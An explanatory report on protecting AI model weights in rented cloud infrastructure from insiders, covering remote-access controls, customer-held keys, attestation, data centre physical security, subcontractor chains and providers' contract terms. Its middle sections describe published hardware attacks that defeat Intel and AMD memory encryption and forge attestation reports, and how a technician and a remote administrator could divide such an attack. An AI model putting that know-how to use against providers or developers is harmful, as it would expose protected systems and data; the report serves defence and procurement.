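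An AI developer has another reason to ask about nationality in advance. If Commerce sends another letter like the one in June, the developer may have only hours to find out which foreign persons can reach its model, including people at its cloud provider. While such an order is in force, it may count as a legal requirement to exclude foreign persons, which a private contract does not. The developer can comply without shutting everything down only if the provider already knows which of its administrators are US persons and can cut off the others' access.

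## Which technical controls limit what remote engineers can do?

The strongest controls leave an engineer with no way to read customer data, so the engineer's honesty matters less. AWS says its staff cannot log in to some of its servers, and some processors encrypt a program's memory so that the machine's administrators cannot read it. Supervision and customer approval are weaker because someone has to judge each request correctly, but a provider can add them to existing systems. With any of these controls, the customer still has to trust the people who write and sign the underlying software.

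### Supervising the engineer

Since September 2025, the Pentagon has required escorts to understand the system being worked on. An escort with that knowledge can catch some harmful commands. A single line that restarts a program is easy to check, but a long script pasted in during an outage is hard even for an expert to check. The escort would catch more by getting the script in advance, running it on a test system and refusing to let it download anything during the session. These precautions slow repairs, and a careful attacker can still write a script that runs harmlessly on a test system.

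A full recording of the session lets a second expert look for anything the escort missed, provided that neither the engineer nor the escort can edit the recording.

The supervisor can also be a colleague who has passed stricter vetting. DISA extends its Impact Level 5 rule on this to Impact Level 6. At that level, temporary administrator rights that could affect systems across the government require a Tier 5 background investigation for the supervisor and a Tier 3 investigation for the subordinate.

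In a 2020 book on secure systems, Google describes its "tool proxy", a program that checks engineers' commands before sending them to Google's servers. The servers refuse direct connections except in emergencies. When an engineer asks to stop a running job, for example, the proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to a group with permission to use that tool. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy then waits for someone from a second group to approve it before running it and returning the output.

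Unlike the escort arrangement, the proxy also checks each command against a list of permitted tools and the software packages they come from. An engineer could not run an unfamiliar script called "fix_servers.sh" just by sending it. This protection works even if the approver is tired or doesn't understand the command.

How much the list restricts an engineer depends on who wrote it. In Google's published example, administrators may run one powerful tool with any parameters once a lead approves. The list would therefore allow them to stop one job or a thousand, and the approver would have to notice the difference. Google can also limit how quickly changes such as restarts take effect, which gives people time to intervene.

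Such lists are better at preventing damage than at keeping data secret. An engineer looking for a fault needs to see the commands' output, which sometimes contains customer data. Google's evidence also concerns damage. The company estimates that Zero Touch Prod, the wider project that includes the proxy, could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it evaluated. Most outages are accidents, so this figure is weak evidence of protection against malicious insiders.

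Google also keeps a "breakglass" route around the proxy for emergencies, because a broken proxy could otherwise block the engineers trying to repair it. Google audits its use, but an insider willing to be caught afterwards could still use it.

### Asking the customer first

Just-in-time access means that an engineer has no permanent administrator rights and receives them for one task and a limited time. An intruder who steals the engineer's password on an ordinary day therefore gets much less. Some providers let the customer make the final decision about each grant. Microsoft's version, Customer Lockbox, is for cases such as a fault that stops a customer from connecting to its own virtual machine. As Microsoft describes the process, a request goes through these steps:

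1. The customer opens a support ticket. A support engineer looks for the fault with standard tools and data that the service generates automatically.
2. If that fails, the engineer, or a colleague with more expertise, asks the just-in-time service for greater rights. The service considers what the engineer wants to reach, how securely the engineer has logged in and what level of permission the job needs. A Microsoft manager may also have to agree.
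3. If the job requires direct access to customer data, Lockbox emails the people whom the customer has chosen as approvers.
4. An approver signs in, reads the request and the original ticket, and approves or denies it. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.
5. If the approver agrees, the engineer gets access for the period stated in the request. Lockbox logs the decision.

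Requiring customer approval stops an engineer from browsing a customer's files without first giving the customer a reason. But the customer approves a purpose and a time period, not each command, so an engineer with a genuine ticket could repair the fault and copy something else in the same session. Refusing is also hard, because the request usually arrives when something the customer needs has broken.

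Lockbox works only if an administrator has switched it on, the customer has a paid support plan, and the approvers have the right roles before a request begins. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst's guide to the company's products, notes that Lockbox covers most of the important Azure services, including virtual machines, storage and Azure OpenAI, but not all Azure services.

Google's equivalent is Access Approval. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, a cryptographic signature protects each request against tampering, and the customer may supply the signing key. The customer can also revoke an approval while it is active, which would help if an engineer's behaviour looked odd.

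A companion service, Access Transparency, gives the customer a log of what Google's staff did and why. Google Cloud says each entry includes the staff member's physical location, employer and job category. A customer worried about foreign-based staff or subcontractors could use these details to count a year's accesses by country and employer. Microsoft does not promise comparable details about the engineer in its guide to Lockbox.

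Both companies allow access without the customer's approval in some circumstances:

| Situation | Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Google Access Approval and Access Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent outage | Lockbox sends no request | Google may approve the request automatically, and logs that it did |
| Legal demand for data | Lockbox sends no request | Google tells the customer if the law allows; otherwise it makes no log entry |
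| Staff see data while doing something else | Lockbox sends no request | Google makes no log entry if the access did not target customer data |

The emergency exception is the broadest. Microsoft applies it to security and abuse investigations as well as outages. The company calls such events rare and says most do not require customer data, but gives no figures. According to Google Cloud (2025), Google's engineers do not need the customer's approval during an outage, but they still cannot bypass the list of people allowed to reach a resource. Google switches off this automatic approval in two of its packages for customers with strict rules about who controls their data, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Google can therefore run a service without the exception, though an outage may last longer if the customer is slow to answer.

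Google's logs have two other gaps. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, they omit access by Google's standard automated systems, which read customer data constantly to provide the service. Logging all of it would make unusual access hard to find. Google relies instead on several people having reviewed the code, so the log would not show access by code that a developer had slipped past the reviewers. The other gap affects BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. According to Google Cloud's *Supported services*, support staff may view the text of a customer's queries without creating a log entry, although viewing the results does create one. Query text can itself contain sensitive information, such as a patient's name when a hospital searches its records for that patient.

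### Keys that the customer holds

A customer-managed key lets the customer decide when the provider's systems may decrypt its stored files. The provider typically encrypts a file with one key, then encrypts that key with a second key that the customer controls. If the customer withdraws the second key, the provider still has the file but cannot decrypt it.

Customers can control their encryption keys to different degrees. In the weaker arrangement, the customer sets the rules for the key, but the key stays in the provider's own key service, so the customer has to trust the people who run that service. In the stronger one, the key stays in another company's system. Google supports this through its External Key Manager. Its Key Access Justifications feature also gives the customer a reason each time Google's systems request to use an externally held key to decrypt data. Google's staff cannot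 decrypt stored data unless the customer approves, so an engineer who copied the encrypted files could not read them without that approval. However, if the outside key system failed, the customer would lose access to the files too.

Control of the keys also makes it easier to leave a provider. DISA requires military customers that encrypt their stored data to delete the keys when they stop using a cloud service, which makes any leftover copies, including backups, unreadable. If someone puts secret data in the wrong cloud by mistake, a customer that controls the keys can erase it this way without alerting the provider. But deleting the keys doesn't affect data that remains unencrypted "in memory of a running virtual machine", so DISA tells these customers to deal with that data separately.

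The same is true of a model's weights, which have to be readable in memory while the model runs. Suppose a developer keeps its key outside the cloud. At 9:00 its server starts and requests the key, the developer's key system approves the request, and the weights load into memory. At 10:00 an administrator who controls the host copies the weights from memory. Copying them doesn't require the key, so the key system's log contains only the normal request from 9:00. If the developer withdrew the key at 11:00, the server couldn't load the weights again, but the administrator would still have the copy.

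Microsoft recommends customer-managed keys as extra protection against accidental exposure, such as when a network engineer captures traffic while troubleshooting. The keys would help only if the captured data were still encrypted with them. If a program had already decrypted the data to send it, the data would need separate encryption in transit.

### Servers without an administrator login

AWS's Nitro System has no account with unrestricted control of the host, according to *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, an article by Liguori, one of the AWS engineers responsible for the service. Most systems keep such an account for emergencies. On Nitro, staff can maintain a server only by sending it requests from a fixed set, none of which can return customer data.

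AWS hired the security company NCC Group to review this design. The reviewers examined seven claims and upheld them all, including that no employee can log in to a host, that every administrative request leaves a log entry and that hosts run only tested and signed software (Redford and Kuan, 2023, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of their report).

According to the report, an AWS operator needs a digital token to send a request, and the token expires quickly and covers only particular servers. Quotas limit how many servers one person can affect in a given time. A malicious operator could still interrupt some customers' work, and Redford and Kuan compare the worst effect to a small hardware failure. They also say the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing its protections. The lack of one is an advantage over Lockbox and Access Approval,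 though it makes faults harder to diagnose.

The review is much better evidence about Nitro's design than about the machines AWS built. Redford and Kuan relied mainly on interviews with Nitro engineers and on AWS's documents, and did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, Nitro's hardware cards or the physical security of the buildings. They also said they could not confirm that what AWS had built matched the design. Liguori's title, which refers to an "independent affirmation" of AWS's capabilities, therefore overstates their findings.

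The claim about stored data covers the disks inside the server and encrypted network disks. AWS still allows customers to create unencrypted network disks, and this part of the guarantee would not cover weights that a developer kept on one.

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor, which NCC Group did not assess. In June 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program inside the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The rest of the hypervisor must go through it and cannot read customer data directly. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS proved mathematically that this program keeps a virtual machine's data from unauthorised readers. The proof covers every possible sequence of the operations it describes, including those that testers might not think to try.

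Those operations are the main ones that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The proof also assumes that the hardware and the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, work correctly. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) write in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that they want to extend the work to other functions, including the management of PCI devices. That extension would matter for AI because PCI is the usual connection between a server's processor and its AI chips. For now, AWS offers the engine on machines with its own Graviton5 processors, so a developer whose AI chips are in servers with another company's processor does not benefit from the proof.

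### Encrypted memory and attestation

Confidential computing usually assumes that an administrator controls the host. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip and decrypts the data only inside itself, so an administrator who copies the memory gets encrypted data. Google sells this as Confidential VM and offers related services for data analysis and machine learning.

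The customer also needs to know that its program is running on such a machine and that nobody has changed the software. Attestation provides this through a signed report from the hardware. A developer can use the report to control the key to its weights, as follows:

1. The developer builds an image, a complete copy of the software with which the machine will start. It calculates the image's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
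2. It encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, with the instruction to release it only to a protected machine with that fingerprint.
3. The machine starts, and its security hardware calculates the fingerprint of the software as it loads.
4. The machine asks for the key. The key service replies with a new random number, and the hardware returns a signed report that contains this number and the fingerprint.
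5. The key service checks that the signature is genuine, that the number is the one it just sent and that the fingerprint is the approved one. If so, it sends the key in a form that only this machine can open.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Suppose an engineer at the provider adds a hidden login to the image. The machine will still start, but its fingerprint will be different, so the key service will not release the key and the weights will stay encrypted. The engineer cannot reuse a report from an unmodified machine, because it will contain an old random number. Nobody has to review the engineer's commands and decide whether they are safe.

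In September 2025, AWS made attestation available for its ordinary virtual machines, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure a machine to lock out their own administrators, but they could not verify that a particular machine was configured this way. AWS has also used attestation in Mantle, the system that runs models for its Bedrock AI service. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that the parts of Mantle that handle model weights and customers' prompts are backed by signed reports.

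A valid report shows which software loaded, but the developer has to judge whether that software is safe. The key service will release the key to any approved image, even one that contains a remote login, saves its memory to an ordinary disk after a crash, or has a flaw that lets an attacker in. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the image small and leave out anything that would help an engineer look inside. This makes repairs harder, as it did for AWS with Nitro.

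For an AI model, the AI chip must also protect its own memory and produce its own attestation report, and its connection to the main processor must be encrypted. Customers should ask a provider about each of these, because a provider that says attestation works on machines with AI chips may mean only the software on the main processor.

This encryption adds some processing time, which varies with the model, the chips and how much data moves between them. A developer should therefore time its own model with the protection on and off before signing a long contract.

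Outside reviews of these systems can be quite limited. In spring 2024 Google hired NCC Group to examine how the confidential mode of Hyperdisk, its network storage, protects the data encryption key. The review took ten person-days and, like the Nitro review, dealt with the design. In that time reviewers could find design flaws but could hardly check all the code that implements the design.

### The people who write and sign updates

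None of these designs removes the need to trust the provider's developers. Nitro servers accept only software with an approved signature, which stops an operator from installing a malicious program. But they would run approved software even if a developer had hidden a harmful change in it.

Providers defend against this by requiring more than one person to agree. Google treats code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it goes into use, as a form of multi-party authorisation, like requiring a second person to approve a risky command. Reviewers work under better conditions than escorts because they usually know the software, can take a day over a difficult change and can ask for tests. Google rightly claims only that its automatic check on new software reduces the chance of one employee acting "alone", because two developers working together could defeat the check, and so could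 one who disguised a deliberate flaw as an ordinary mistake. Google also permits some exceptions, which a central security team monitors through internal logs.

Redford and Kuan are more confident about AWS. They conclude that its procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions. They base this partly on the commercial harm AWS would suffer if its staff could read customer data. That is a sensible point about the company's incentives, but a developer who has taken a bribe has different ones.

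Attestation can give the customer some control over updates. If an update changes software that the attestation report covers, the fingerprint changes too, and the key service withholds the key until the customer approves the new version. But a customer who receives a new fingerprint without source code is much like an escort who cannot read a script, and must either refuse the update and lose the service or approve something they do not understand. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs of the Isolation Engine, which would help with that one component.

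Customers also have to trust the hardware's signature. Anyone who could sign false firmware, or steal the key the hardware uses to sign its reports, could make an unprotected machine look safe. On AWS, part of the Nitro System produces the report, so AWS is vouching for its own machines. When a separate chip maker signs the report, the provider's staff would need that company's help or its keys to forge one. This division of power is worthwhile, although the customer then has to trust two companies.

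If the provider runs both the service that checks the reports and the key service, an engineer who can alter either one may be able to obtain the key without attacking the protected machine. Microsoft lists its checking service, Azure Attestation, among those that Customer Lockbox covers, which suggests that its engineers may occasionally need access to customer data there. A developer can avoid relying on the provider by checking the reports and holding the keys on its own premises or with another company.

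A provider's management could also change the system deliberately, perhaps because a government had ordered it to. Redford and Kuan explicitly gave no assurance about future policy changes, whether AWS chose them or was forced to make them. A customer that holds its own keys and checks every fingerprint has some chance of noticing such a change, provided the report covers the altered software. But that customer also has to approve genuine security fixes before its machines can use them, and it remains exposed to each flaw while it examines the fix.

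## How can hardware technicians and subcontractors be controlled?

A provider can encrypt drives so that a thief can't read the data, and can deter tampering by controlling who enters the server room and watching what they do there. Protecting a running server from someone who can open it is much harder. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated the memory protection in Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The people who open servers often work for a subcontractor, whose contract may leave out the security duties that the customer negotiated with the provider.

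### What technicians do

Technicians spend much of their time replacing parts. In a large data centre, drives, memory modules, AI chips and network equipment fail regularly, and somebody has to go to the rack and change them. The main jobs carry different risks:

| Job | What a dishonest technician could take | What the technician could change |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a drive | Files, usually encrypted | Fit a drive with altered firmware |
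| Replace memory or an AI chip | Little, because the contents fade once the power is off | Add a device that reads or alters data after the restart |
| Replace a switch or cable | Any traffic that is not encrypted | Add a tap, or a second route out of the building |
| Restart or reinstall a server | Whatever appears on an attached screen | Start the machine with different software, if its firmware allows this |

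Replacing memory or an AI chip is probably a technician's best opportunity to tamper with a server, although it gives them almost nothing to carry away that day. The server is already open, the technician has a good reason to handle its parts, and anything added may stay there until the next repair.

In an ordinary shared cloud, a technician has trouble finding a particular customer's machine, because thousands of servers look the same and a work order can give the rack and the faulty part without naming the customer. An AI developer that rents a whole building loses this protection, since everyone who works there knows whose models are on the machines.

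### One failed drive

Suppose a drive fails in a server that stores model weights. A careful provider would handle it roughly like this:

1. **Work order.** Monitoring software detects the fault and opens an order that gives the rack, the slot and the drive's serial number. The door system admits technicians only if they have an open order, so nobody can invent a repair.
2. **Encryption.** The storage system rebuilds the lost files from other copies. The provider then deletes the key that encrypted the failed drive, which makes its contents unreadable.
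3. **Two people.** Two technicians enter, each with their own badge. One removes the drive while the other checks the slot and serial number against the order.
4. **Serial-number check.** They scan the drive into a locked bin. The replacement comes from sealed stock, and they check its number against the purchase record.
5. **Witnessed destruction.** Someone who did not remove the drive scans it out of the bin and compares the number with the order. A witness watches it go through a shredder on the site, and both people sign the record.

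Encryption is the main safeguard. If it holds, nobody can read the data on a missing drive, and the other steps mainly protect against a mistake in the encryption. Encryption also divides responsibility between people, because the staff who manage the keys never handle the drives.

Deleting a drive's encryption key works well only if the provider used the key for that drive alone. DISA warns that destroying a key can make other data unreadable too, and tells military customers not to encrypt large amounts of data with one key. If a thousand drives shared a key and one failed, the provider could not delete the key without making the other drives unreadable.

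A thief could also defeat the serial-number check by peeling the label off the drive, sticking it on a worthless one and putting that in the bin. Reading the number electronically would expose the swap, but a broken drive may not respond. The second technician is therefore important at step 3, but is little help if the two are colluding or if one has gone to fetch a tool.

At Impact Levels 4 and 5, DISA requires providers to purge a drive before they reuse or dispose of it. Purging means removing the data so thoroughly that a laboratory could not recover it. If providers cannot clear or purge a drive, or doubt that the erasure worked, they must physically destroy it. This duty continues after a customer leaves, so a provider may be destroying a former customer's drives years later.

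### Attacks on a running server

Drives are the easier problem, because the data on them can stay encrypted. Confidential computing is supposed to give similar protection to data in memory. Intel sells two versions, SGX, which can protect a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP. Researchers have broken all three by fitting a small device between a server's processor and its memory:

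| Attack | Year | What failed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP, on servers with the older DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | SGX attestation, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts |

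KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, named data centre maintenance staff as one way to get the necessary access and said the attack would leave no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted a key that SGX uses to sign attestation reports. The same group then extended its work to newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, point out that earlier research had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss them as feasible only for well-funded laboratories.

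The DDRop attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, uses a device that makes the memory discard new data, so the processor goes on using old data, whereas the TEE.fail device only listened to memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) says that someone can install the device in minutes during a single visit, and lists rogue technicians and contractors among the people who might. The paper's price of $159 leaves out assembly and research, so it understates what the first attacker would have spent.

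The attacks are also harder than their price suggests. At least three of the four require control of the server's system software as well as physical access to the rack. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes but needs a compromised operating system kernel, the core program that controls the machine. A technician without administrator rights could not carry out that attack alone.

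However, two people could divide the job. Once the DDRop device is installed, the rest of the attack happens entirely in software, so a technician in Texas could install the device and an administrator on another continent could do the rest. A provider should avoid giving anyone both rack access and administrator rights on the same machines. Excluding engineers abroad would remove one possible accomplice, but a local administrator could do the same work.

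### Forged attestation reports

For an AI developer, the most serious result is that De Meulemeester and colleagues forged attestation reports, which a key service may rely on before releasing the key to the weights. They started their own virtual machine, which could have contained any backdoor, and made it report the fingerprint of a legitimate machine. A key service that relied on the report would have sent the key to the attacker.

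Chuang and colleagues obtained the signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign reports for machines that had no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check while running programs unprotected, by presenting a report from an Nvidia AI chip in another computer as if the chip were in their own. This worked without breaking into the chip, because nothing reliably tied the chip to the server around it.

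Intel offers a stronger setting for TDX that blocks part of the DDRop attack. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers read another customer's memory only under the default setting, but forged the fingerprint under both. A developer that rents TDX machines should ask for the stronger setting.

### The chip makers' position

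Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Their published threat models, which state the attacks a product is meant to resist, exclude this kind of physical attack. AMD gave this as its reason for not planning a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its response to Battering RAM. Four weeks later, it gave the same answer to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also kept to its earlier position in its own response, *TEE.fail* (2025).

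The makers have a reasonable engineering argument for this. They designed these processors for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep strangers away from the machines. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks better but covered far less memory. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to the simpler encryption that Intel adopted to raise the memory limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A large AI model needs the higher limit. The protection is also still useful against an administrator who has no accomplice in the building.

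But companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself, and the provider employs or hires the technicians. According to Chuang and colleagues, the makers' position means that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". A customer who already trusted everyone at the provider would have much less reason to buy the feature.

### Fixes in 2026

Nobody has yet fixed the underlying weakness in these processors. Intel told Chuang's team that it could not change the memory encryption with a software update. Sakurai concludes in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026".

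In December 2025 AMD released updates against a different physical attack that could have let an intruder run code on the processor's security component. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the updates as an extra layer of defence, since that attack also fell outside the threat model. AMD is evidently willing to fix a physical weakness when new firmware is enough. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that the company was building physical protection into its silicon. This appears to concern Versal, a line of reprogrammable chips, and not the server processors that researchers attacked.

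Intel plans to retire SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. That alone will not solve the problem, because TEE.fail and DDRop both broke TDX.

Most of the practical progress has been in proving who holds a machine. Each of these processors has a unique identifier. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that guards the machines signs a list of their identifiers, and the customer checks that each attestation report comes from a processor on the list. The check added about five milliseconds in tests. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that ties a report to the provider.

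These checks would stop an outsider who attacks a server at home and passes it off as part of a guarded data centre. They would not stop a technician inside that data centre, because the server they target is on the list. Sakurai treats attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines as out of scope and makes the organisation responsible for guarding those machines. The customer therefore still depends on the locks, cameras and people at the site.

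### Guarding the room

DISA's January 2025 guide contains a fairly concrete standard for guarding equipment in a commercial data centre. It applies when the Defense Department wants to treat its private equipment in somebody else's building as if it were inside a military base. The main physical conditions are:

- The equipment sits in its own cage or room, or at least in locked cabinets with closed sides that nobody can remove.
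- An automated system controls entry with a token, a biometric check or both. It admits only authorised people, records who enters and leaves, and raises an alert after a failed or unauthorised attempt.
- The building's owner watches access from outside the space with video cameras and an intrusion alarm.
- Staff control visitors and escort them where necessary.

DISA does not require this for every military system. At levels 4 and 5, its ordinary rules on separating customers do not cover physical space, so the department's servers may be in the same hall as a retailer's. A private customer that wants a cage would have to ask for one.

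The conditions are good at keeping out people who have no reason to be there, but a technician with a valid order meets all of them. The outside camera and the entry log both show that the technician went in at 2:10 and came out at 2:40, but not whether the technician installed the correct memory module or one with something attached.

A camera inside the space might show this. DISA "highly" recommends, but does not require, inside cameras and motion alarms operated by the department. For an AI developer, this recommendation, including the part about who operates the cameras, is more useful than some of the requirements. If the provider's staff control the recordings, a dishonest employee may be able to delete the relevant footage.

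Even a good recording is useful only if somebody compares it with the work. A provider could match every entry to a work order and ask why a ten-minute repair took forty minutes. It could also have a second technician inspect a sample of repaired servers for parts that are not listed in the inventory. The second person in the room must know what the inside of the server should look like, just as Microsoft's escorts needed to understand the commands they pasted.

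A cage does not prevent tampering that happens before the equipment arrives. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that during delivery someone could plant a device or swap in a modified memory module. The provider needs to inspect new servers and spare parts before they enter the protected space.

### Who works for whom

All of this assumes that one organisation controls the building and the people in it. Large AI data centres often involve several. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a well-known example, and in 2025 the companies involved described their roles roughly as follows:

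| Role | Company |
|---|---|
| Develops the wider campus and its power supply | Lancium |
| Owns the data centre buildings | A joint venture of Crusoe, which built them, with the investors Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Rents the buildings and runs the AI hardware | Oracle |
| Rents the computing capacity and trains models on it | OpenAI |

Each of these companies can have its own contractors, such as guards, electricians, cooling engineers and the equipment makers' repair staff. The developer at the end of the chain owns the weights but may have a contract with only one of the other companies.

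Suppose that a developer in this position obtains a promise from its cloud provider that two vetted people will be present whenever anyone opens a server. The duty could disappear at any of these links:

1. **Developer to cloud provider.** The contract refers to the provider's "employees". Half of the technicians work for an outside firm, so the promise does not cover them.
2. **Cloud provider to building owner.** The two signed a lease before the developer became a customer. It lets the owner's staff enter any room in an emergency and does not mention vetting.
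3. **Building owner to maintenance firm.** The owner asks for "background checks". The firm looks for criminal convictions in one state, while the developer had in mind an investigation of employment, finances and foreign ties.
4. **Maintenance firm to staffing agency.** The regular engineer is ill and the agency sends a substitute at 3 a.m. The guard finds the agency's name on the list and opens the door.

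Each company in this example did what it had promised to the one above it, and the developer would probably learn of the gap only after an incident.

A flow-down clause is meant to close such gaps by putting the same duty in every subcontract along the chain. DISA applies its whole guide this way, covering maintenance contractors who might have access to customer information or could affect the service's security. The Defense Department's procurement clauses also extend duties to subcontractors. In the example above, a flow-down clause would have required the staffing agency to send someone with the agreed vetting.

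The clause passes on only written requirements. If those call for a clearance but not technical skill, the subcontractor may hire people like Microsoft's escorts, who were cleared but often could not judge the work they oversaw.

Flow-down clauses also become harder to enforce further down the chain. A developer can normally sue the provider it has a contract with, but usually not the staffing agency three contracts away. Large equipment makers and other companies with standard terms may refuse to change them for one customer. Evidence of compliance also becomes weaker. DISA requires providers to collect yearly audit reports from subcontractors, including the data centres that house their equipment, but these reports support financial audits and contain little about who opened a server.

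The safest arrangement is therefore for whoever runs the hardware to control entry to the server hall and admit people by name, after checking that each one has the agreed vetting. Anyone without it, such as the landlord's electrician or a substitute technician called in at night, enters with an escort or waits. DISA follows the same principle for cleaners and building maintenance workers. This will delay some repairs, and fire crews will have to be an exception, but it prevents a mistake in a subcontract from leaving an unvetted person alone with the servers.

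## Which personnel terms have cloud providers accepted in contracts?

Cloud providers have agreed to limit which staff may run a service, mostly for governments and customers in regulated markets. An ordinary customer gets promises about confidentiality, limited access and outside audits, but has no say over who does the work or where they live. The main exception is in Europe, where a private company can now buy cloud services from AWS under a contract that requires operators to work inside the European Union.

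### What every customer gets

Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum, which forms part of its contracts with business customers, sets out the company's ordinary duties (Microsoft, 2025). The April 2025 edition has fairly strong rules on how staff obtain access. For Microsoft's core online services, staff have "no standing access" to customer data, and any access they need is temporary. Technical support workers may have access only when they need it. Everyone who handles the data must keep it confidential, even after leaving the job.

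The addendum is weaker on screening. Its passage on human resources covers security training but not background checks. Microsoft promises to follow ISO 27001 and 27002, international security standards that include staff screening, but these leave much of the detail to the employer.

In practice, Microsoft does more than this for its staff in the United States. Its Azure documentation lists checks of a new employee's education and seven years of work and criminal history, along with searches of government lists of people under sanctions or export restrictions. Microsoft repeats the criminal and list checks every two years, and if a check lapses, it cuts off the employee's access until the check is renewed. Outside the United States, the process varies, but it includes an international criminal history check where local law allows one.

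A customer might struggle to enforce those practices. Under the addendum, the measures and commitments it contains are "Microsoft's only responsibility with respect to the security of that data". A help page describing background checks is useful evidence of what the company does, but not obviously a promise to keep doing it.

AWS commits to background checks by contract, at least for its European Sovereign Cloud. AWS (2025) promises that each employee will undergo an investigation that AWS considers "reasonable and appropriate" for the job and the level of access, where the law permits. Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* (2024) adds data protection terms to Google's ordinary agreements for its cloud platform and office software.

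Providers also tell customers which outside companies, known in data protection law as subprocessors, may handle their data. In its April 2025 terms, Microsoft promised six months' notice before giving a new subprocessor access to customer data. In May 2026 it cut this to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI functions, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Customers can switch off the new AI subprocessor, but only until six months after the notice. Microsoft has since issued another edition of the terms, dated November 2026, so the current wording may differ.

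A customer who objects to a subprocessor can generally only cancel the service. Microsoft charges no termination fee, but a customer who bought the product as part of a suite has to cancel the whole suite. PPC Land considers this too expensive for most businesses, which seems right for a company that keeps its email and files in the suite.

In its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS gives customers 30 days' notice of a new subprocessor. A customer who objects may end the agreement, stop using the service in question, or move its data to another EU region where the subprocessor does not work. But that region may be an ordinary AWS region, so a customer who moves to avoid one subprocessor could lose all of the Sovereign Cloud's special restrictions on staff.

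### Audits

Both companies choose and pay their own auditors. Microsoft has its security audited at least once a year and lets customers read the confidential reports. A customer may ask for a separate audit only if the existing material cannot reasonably meet its legal requirements. The customer must then hire an accredited firm, agree on the scope and fees with Microsoft, and pay for the time Microsoft's staff spend on the audit.

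In AWS's European contract, customers exercise their right to an audit by instructing AWS to carry out the annual audit it already commissions. They may ask for something different, and may end the agreement if AWS refuses.

Such audits are better for testing a process than for finding out what particular people did. Microsoft, for example, cites an outside auditor's report as evidence that it has procedures for giving engineers temporary access. This is useful, but a customer normally can't learn from a report on the whole service who looked at its files, or from which country.

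### What the ordinary terms leave out

The largest omission is where staff are located. Under the April 2025 terms, customers authorise Microsoft to transfer their data to "the United States or any other country" in which it or its subprocessors operate. The company makes separate promises about storing and processing European customers' data in the European Union, but these still allow staff elsewhere to view some of it remotely.

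Subprocessor notices do not fill this gap, because they cover companies, not individual workers. Customers also consent in advance to Microsoft's use of its own affiliates. If Microsoft moved a support team from its Dublin office to a Shanghai affiliate already on its subprocessor list, it would not be engaging a new subprocessor and might not have to tell anyone.

An ordinary customer cannot reject a particular engineer. Approval tools such as Customer Lockbox let the customer refuse some individual requests for access, but the same engineer can make another request later.

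How each contract defines the data it protects also matters to AI developers, because model weights are not normally personal data. AWS's duties to announce subprocessors and share audit reports are in an annex on personal data, where "Customer Data" means only the personal data that a customer uploads. AWS may therefore have no duty under that annex to announce a new subcontractor that handles only weights. Its promises about European staff and general security are in other parts of the contract and cover all the customer's content. Microsoft uses "Customer Data" more broadly, for data that may include personal data.

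### American staff for American governments

The best-known staff restrictions are in separate clouds for the US public sector. According to Microsoft, Azure Government has the same security controls as ordinary Azure and adds contractual commitments to store the customer's data in the United States and to limit "potential access to systems processing customer data to screened US persons". Because of the word "potential", the limit covers anyone who could reach the systems, even if they never look at the data.

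Microsoft's practice is stricter than that contractual wording. A US person may be a permanent resident, but Microsoft requires employees with physical or remote access to its US government systems to prove citizenship with an unexpired US passport.

According to a table in the Microsoft documentation, the company adds a fingerprint check once a state signs an agreement on criminal-justice data, and a Tier 3 background investigation once a federal agency signs a contract. But according to the same page, all operators now undergo the Tier 3 investigation, so the table may describe an older practice. Either way, Microsoft introduced the tougher screening because government customers required it.

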